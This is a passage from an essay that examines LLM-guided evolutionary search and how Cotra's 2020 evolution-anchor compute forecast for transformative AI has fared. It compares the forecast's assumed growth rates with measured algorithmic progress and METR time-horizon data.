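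AlphaEvolve searches for objects with good scores, while these systems search for proofs, so the comparison isn't direct. Still, the systems without a population went much further within about a year, which would be surprising if AlphaEvolve's success came mainly from selection, and less surprising if most of the ability came from the language models.

### What TerraLingua counts as novelty

All these searches stop being useful once they reach the goal someone set. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes language model agents that live in a shared world with no task to complete. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they have to find food, and each lives at most 100 time steps. They can send messages, share or steal energy, reproduce, and leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read and change. Children inherit their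 parent's personality traits with random changes, but every agent uses the same fixed language model.

The researchers call a world open-ended if it keeps producing new things while preserving and building on the old ones. A second language model, outside the world, gives each new artifact a novelty score from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier artifacts. The first bulletin board can score highly, but later ones score lower. This model also identifies which earlier artifacts influenced each new one, producing a family tree. In one branch, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed master plan.

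| Version of the world | Average survival of the population (steps, maximum 3,000) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents encouraged to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents told only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents can't read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote many artifacts but neglected to eat or reproduce. Populations that couldn't read artifacts lasted longest and still wrote a great many, so the number of artifacts doesn't show that a culture is accumulating. The family trees are better evidence, although they depend on a language model's judgment.

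A more serious limitation for studying intelligence is that the novelty score compares an artifact only with others in the same world, not with what the agents' model had already learned in training. A bulletin board counts as new to the grid even though the model had learned about bulletin boards from human writing. To show that such a world can produce new abilities, researchers would need to find agents doing something that the same model could not have done at the start.

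### Informed and blind variation

One of AlphaEvolve's successful runs shows how much a language model contributes to each change. For matrix multiplication, the starting program already used gradient descent with a standard method, Adam. AlphaEvolve reached the improved program in 15 mutations. One change replaced Adam with a variant called AdamW. Random mutation might have managed that, since the names differ by one letter, but only because people had already written AdamW and put it in the software library. Another change added more than 20 lines that push the numbers in the solution towards whole and half numbers. Most of those lines are useless until the rest are in place, so random mutation would have to produce many of them without any improvement in the score along the way. The language model could write them together, and the researchers had asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt.

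*EvoMaestro* (2026) likewise contrasts the random changes of classical evolutionary algorithms with a language model's "deliberate and semantically meaningful" edits. A language model also gets more information from each failure. Natural selection gets only a total score, as in Valiant's model, but a language model can read an error message and fix the line that caused it. Turing expected human experimenters to have the same advantage over evolution.

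Systems such as AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are good evidence that selection is useful when the changes are informed, but not that blind mutation would reach the same results with more computation. Their ablations all kept a language model. Testing blind mutation would require a control that replaces the model with random edits and keeps the store of earlier programs and the fitness function.

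The model's knowledge also took computation to acquire. Suppose a model uses 10^11 weights and handles 20,000 tokens for each proposal. At two operations per weight per token, 5,000 proposals take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the runs that score them. That is about a millionth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. Someone who counts only the search will greatly underestimate the computation needed to get the same results without a trained model.

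There is a good argument that natural mutation isn't entirely blind either. Mutations happen regardless of what an organism needs, but their effects depend on how its genome and development are organised, and that organisation evolved. A mutation that lengthens a leg doesn't need separate mutations to lengthen the muscles, nerves and blood vessels, because these grow to fit the bone. Zhang and colleagues cite the biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner to support the idea that evolution keeps increasing the capacity to evolve. If that is right, a language model is similar to an evolved genome in making changes more likely to be useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this view, because it kept improving for longer when the agents making the changes could also improve.

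According to this argument, the two kinds of variation differ in degree, but that doesn't make blind artificial evolution more promising. Nature's helpful encodings developed over a long history, and someone who starts with random mutation and a simple encoding would have to repeat that history or design a substitute. A language model works as a substitute, at least for writing code, but developers make it by gradient descent on human writing.

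## How forecasts that used the evolution anchor have fared

Very large training runs produce the language models behind systems like AlphaEvolve. In 2020, Cotra forecast how large a run would have to be to produce transformative AI, and when developers could afford one. Six years later, we can compare several of her assumptions with what happened.

### How the 2020 forecast worked

Cotra's model compares the computation AI needs with the computation available. She estimated the computation needed with a weighted mix of her anchors. To estimate the computation available, she projected how much companies would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Multiplying the yearly growth factors for these three gives the yearly growth in effective computation. Effective computation doubles if a developer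 uses twice as many chips, or if a new algorithm gets the same result with half as many operations.

In a simplified version of the model:

years from 2020 = log₁₀(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP of the largest run in 2020) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is close to the middle of Cotra's anchors, effective computation has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold a year this takes 30 years, so transformative AI would arrive in 2050. Cotra's full model used a probability distribution for the FLOP needed, and its median arrival date was also around 2050.

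In 2022, she moved her median to 2040. A reader's comment on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes her as saying that the change came mostly from further thought and discussion, and less from events. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### What the anchor's weight changes

At 2.5-fold growth, 10^41 FLOP only comes within reach around 2065. The evolution anchor therefore adds little to the probability of transformative AI by 2050. If it adds nothing, the 50% probability by 2050 must come entirely from the five smaller anchors, which have 80% of the weight. Changing the evolution anchor's weight, and sharing the difference among those five, gives:

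| Weight of the evolution anchor | Probability of transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 3% (Hobbhahn) | 54% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |

Cotra's model gives less than a 10% chance of AI arriving by about 2030, so between then and 2050 the probability rises by an average of at least two percentage points a year. At that rate, removing the evolution anchor makes the median about three years earlier. The effect is probably smaller, because her distribution for this anchor has a long tail below 10^41.

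In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the other anchors hardly matter either, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the human brain anchor, with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

### The error in the growth rate

Alexander looked for the mistake in the other half of the model. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Effective computation had grown about 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

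Alexander gives the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected as 3.6-fold, the same number as the measured growth in physical computation. One of the two may be a slip. Davidson's original settings come to about 2.5-fold, which also fits Cotra's date better. The error is large either way:

| FLOP needed (2020 algorithms) | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 3.6-fold | Growth of 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
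| 10^35 | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^41 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold per year, the evolution anchor comes within reach 13 years earlier than the much smaller requirement did at 2.5-fold growth. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, while an error in an anchor enters the calculation only once. Alexander's post gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude too high, but at the measured rate that error would delay the date by only about four years.

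The dates for 10^41 are illustrative, because growth this fast can't continue for long. Reaching the anchor in 2037 would take a training run of about 5 × 10^32 physical FLOP, millions of times larger than typical runs in 2026.

According to Alexander, Crox's recalculation with Epoch's numbers puts AGI in 2030. Faster growth may not explain the whole change from Davidson's date, because Epoch's growth rates alone bring it forward by only about six years. The rest depends on assuming that AI needs less computation than Davidson thought.

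Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate if forecasters expected 3.6-fold growth, and somewhat over half if they expected 2.5-fold. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, a newer network could match AlexNet with about 44 times less training computation, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 30% because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and the measured 200%.

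Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, in that researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy tasks like this and hard ones.

Even the corrected rate may not hold at every scale of computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer with an older architecture, the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times at 10^17, and an extrapolation to the scale of the original 2017 Transformer gives 91 times. If much of the gain from algorithms appears only when developers also add computation, forecasters can't treat the two as independent. Applying today's rate of algorithmic progress to a scale as large as 10^41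 FLOP is especially risky.

A reader of the post-mortem, David Schneider-Joseph, found another problem, which Alexander published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model applies algorithmic progress from a starting date, so the estimate has to be tied to a particular year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, moving the start by 20 years changes the computing requirement by 9.5 orders of magnitude. The evolution anchor has the same weakness, since its count of worms isn't tied to 2020 either.

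Another reader suspected that social pressure had determined the forecast, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly. Alexander replied that she had very little data on algorithmic progress and that most of her other inputs were about right. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision changed about five other things, so she could have reached an earlier date. The record doesn't settle whether social pressure determined the forecast, but it shows that a reasonable-looking version of the model could have given either the date she published or an earlier one.

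### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the whole method was flawed. He argued that biological quantities don't constrain engineered systems, because a machine can use computation in a completely different way from a brain or a population of evolving animals. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent, much as aeroplanes went from impossible to build in 1900 to possible in 1920.

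Cotra used the evolution anchor only as a loose upper bound and gave most of the weight to smaller amounts of compute.

Nothing since 2020 has contradicted the bound, but this is only weak evidence that it is correct, because refuting it would require someone to use the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP and fail. Events have supported Yudkowsky's more practical point that such a number is little help in predicting a date.

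Yudkowsky's expectation of a new approach has held up less well. Alexander notes that developers have made most of their progress by scaling up deep learning, much as Cotra assumed. He sees one change of pace after 2020, around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Alexander doesn't think this was the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind.

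Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s even if deep learning was too slow, because people would then find something faster. Alexander thinks this was basically right. It was also a safer prediction than Cotra's, since Yudkowsky gave a direction but no rate that anyone could check.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that computing power would keep growing. With enough growth, even an absurd method such as simulating the whole history of animals becomes feasible. He only briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter more than his main objection. Hobbhahn came closer to identifying the problem by criticising the model for using fixed values instead of distributions that change over time.

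The growth rate has changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In February, Alexander wrote that AI improving itself had barely begun to have effects. By November, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, had made a "strong update towards shorter timelines", even though his model already included AI improving itself.

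### The anchor beside current models

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes training after pretraining, though one participant notes that the largest models may have used more. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would be 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

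Cotra stated the anchor in terms of 2020 algorithms, though. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, a FLOP now accomplishes about 700 times as much, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor, and between five and six below the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of the hypothesis Cotra weighted most heavily.

The two totals also cover different things. Cotra's includes even the animals that left no descendants, while Anthropic's covers only the run that produced the finished model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers use a lot of computation on experiments to find a good training recipe. Even if those experiments took 100 times as much computation as the final run, the physical gap would still be 13 orders of magnitude.

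Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which are mostly in software and have checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

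In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The November result is close to her January prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

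*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so here too an error in the level matters less than an error in the growth rate would.

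Models do less well when success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore produces a model with great ability at many long technical tasks, but one that cannot yet do everything a human mind can.

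### What the human text is worth

The gap would mean that engineers are at least a trillion times as efficient as natural selection if training a model and evolving an animal were comparable searches, but these models, like GPT-4, learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that what people call algorithmic progress includes better data, so some of the measured efficiency comes from choosing better text.

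We can roughly estimate how much computation human brains did to produce that text. Suppose people wrote the 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen 2.5 at one token a second. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, writing them took about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The writers also had to grow up and learn. If there were a billion of them and each took 20 years, that adds about 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
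|---|---|
| Training most 2026 Claude models | Under 10^26 |
| Brain activity while people wrote 18 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^28 |
| Brain activity while a billion writers grew up | 6 × 10^32 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 |

The middle two rows depend on guesses about typing speed and the number of writers, and people probably didn't write all of the tokens. Even so, the brain activity behind the text probably involved more computation than developers used to train models on it. Developers don't have to repeat that brain activity, so the low training figures don't measure how much computation it would take to develop intelligence without human writing.

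Models also learn through reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer that no person wrote. This progress shows that models can improve beyond the text they imitate. But developers apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned language, mathematics and programming from people, so the results don't show how much computation it takes to reach that starting point.

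Measuring that amount of computation would require training a system from random weights, without human text or demonstrations, in a world where it had to develop such abilities for itself. The Harvard ecology is one of the experiments that have come closest to this so far, and the most notable behaviour to evolve there was fetching food from land.
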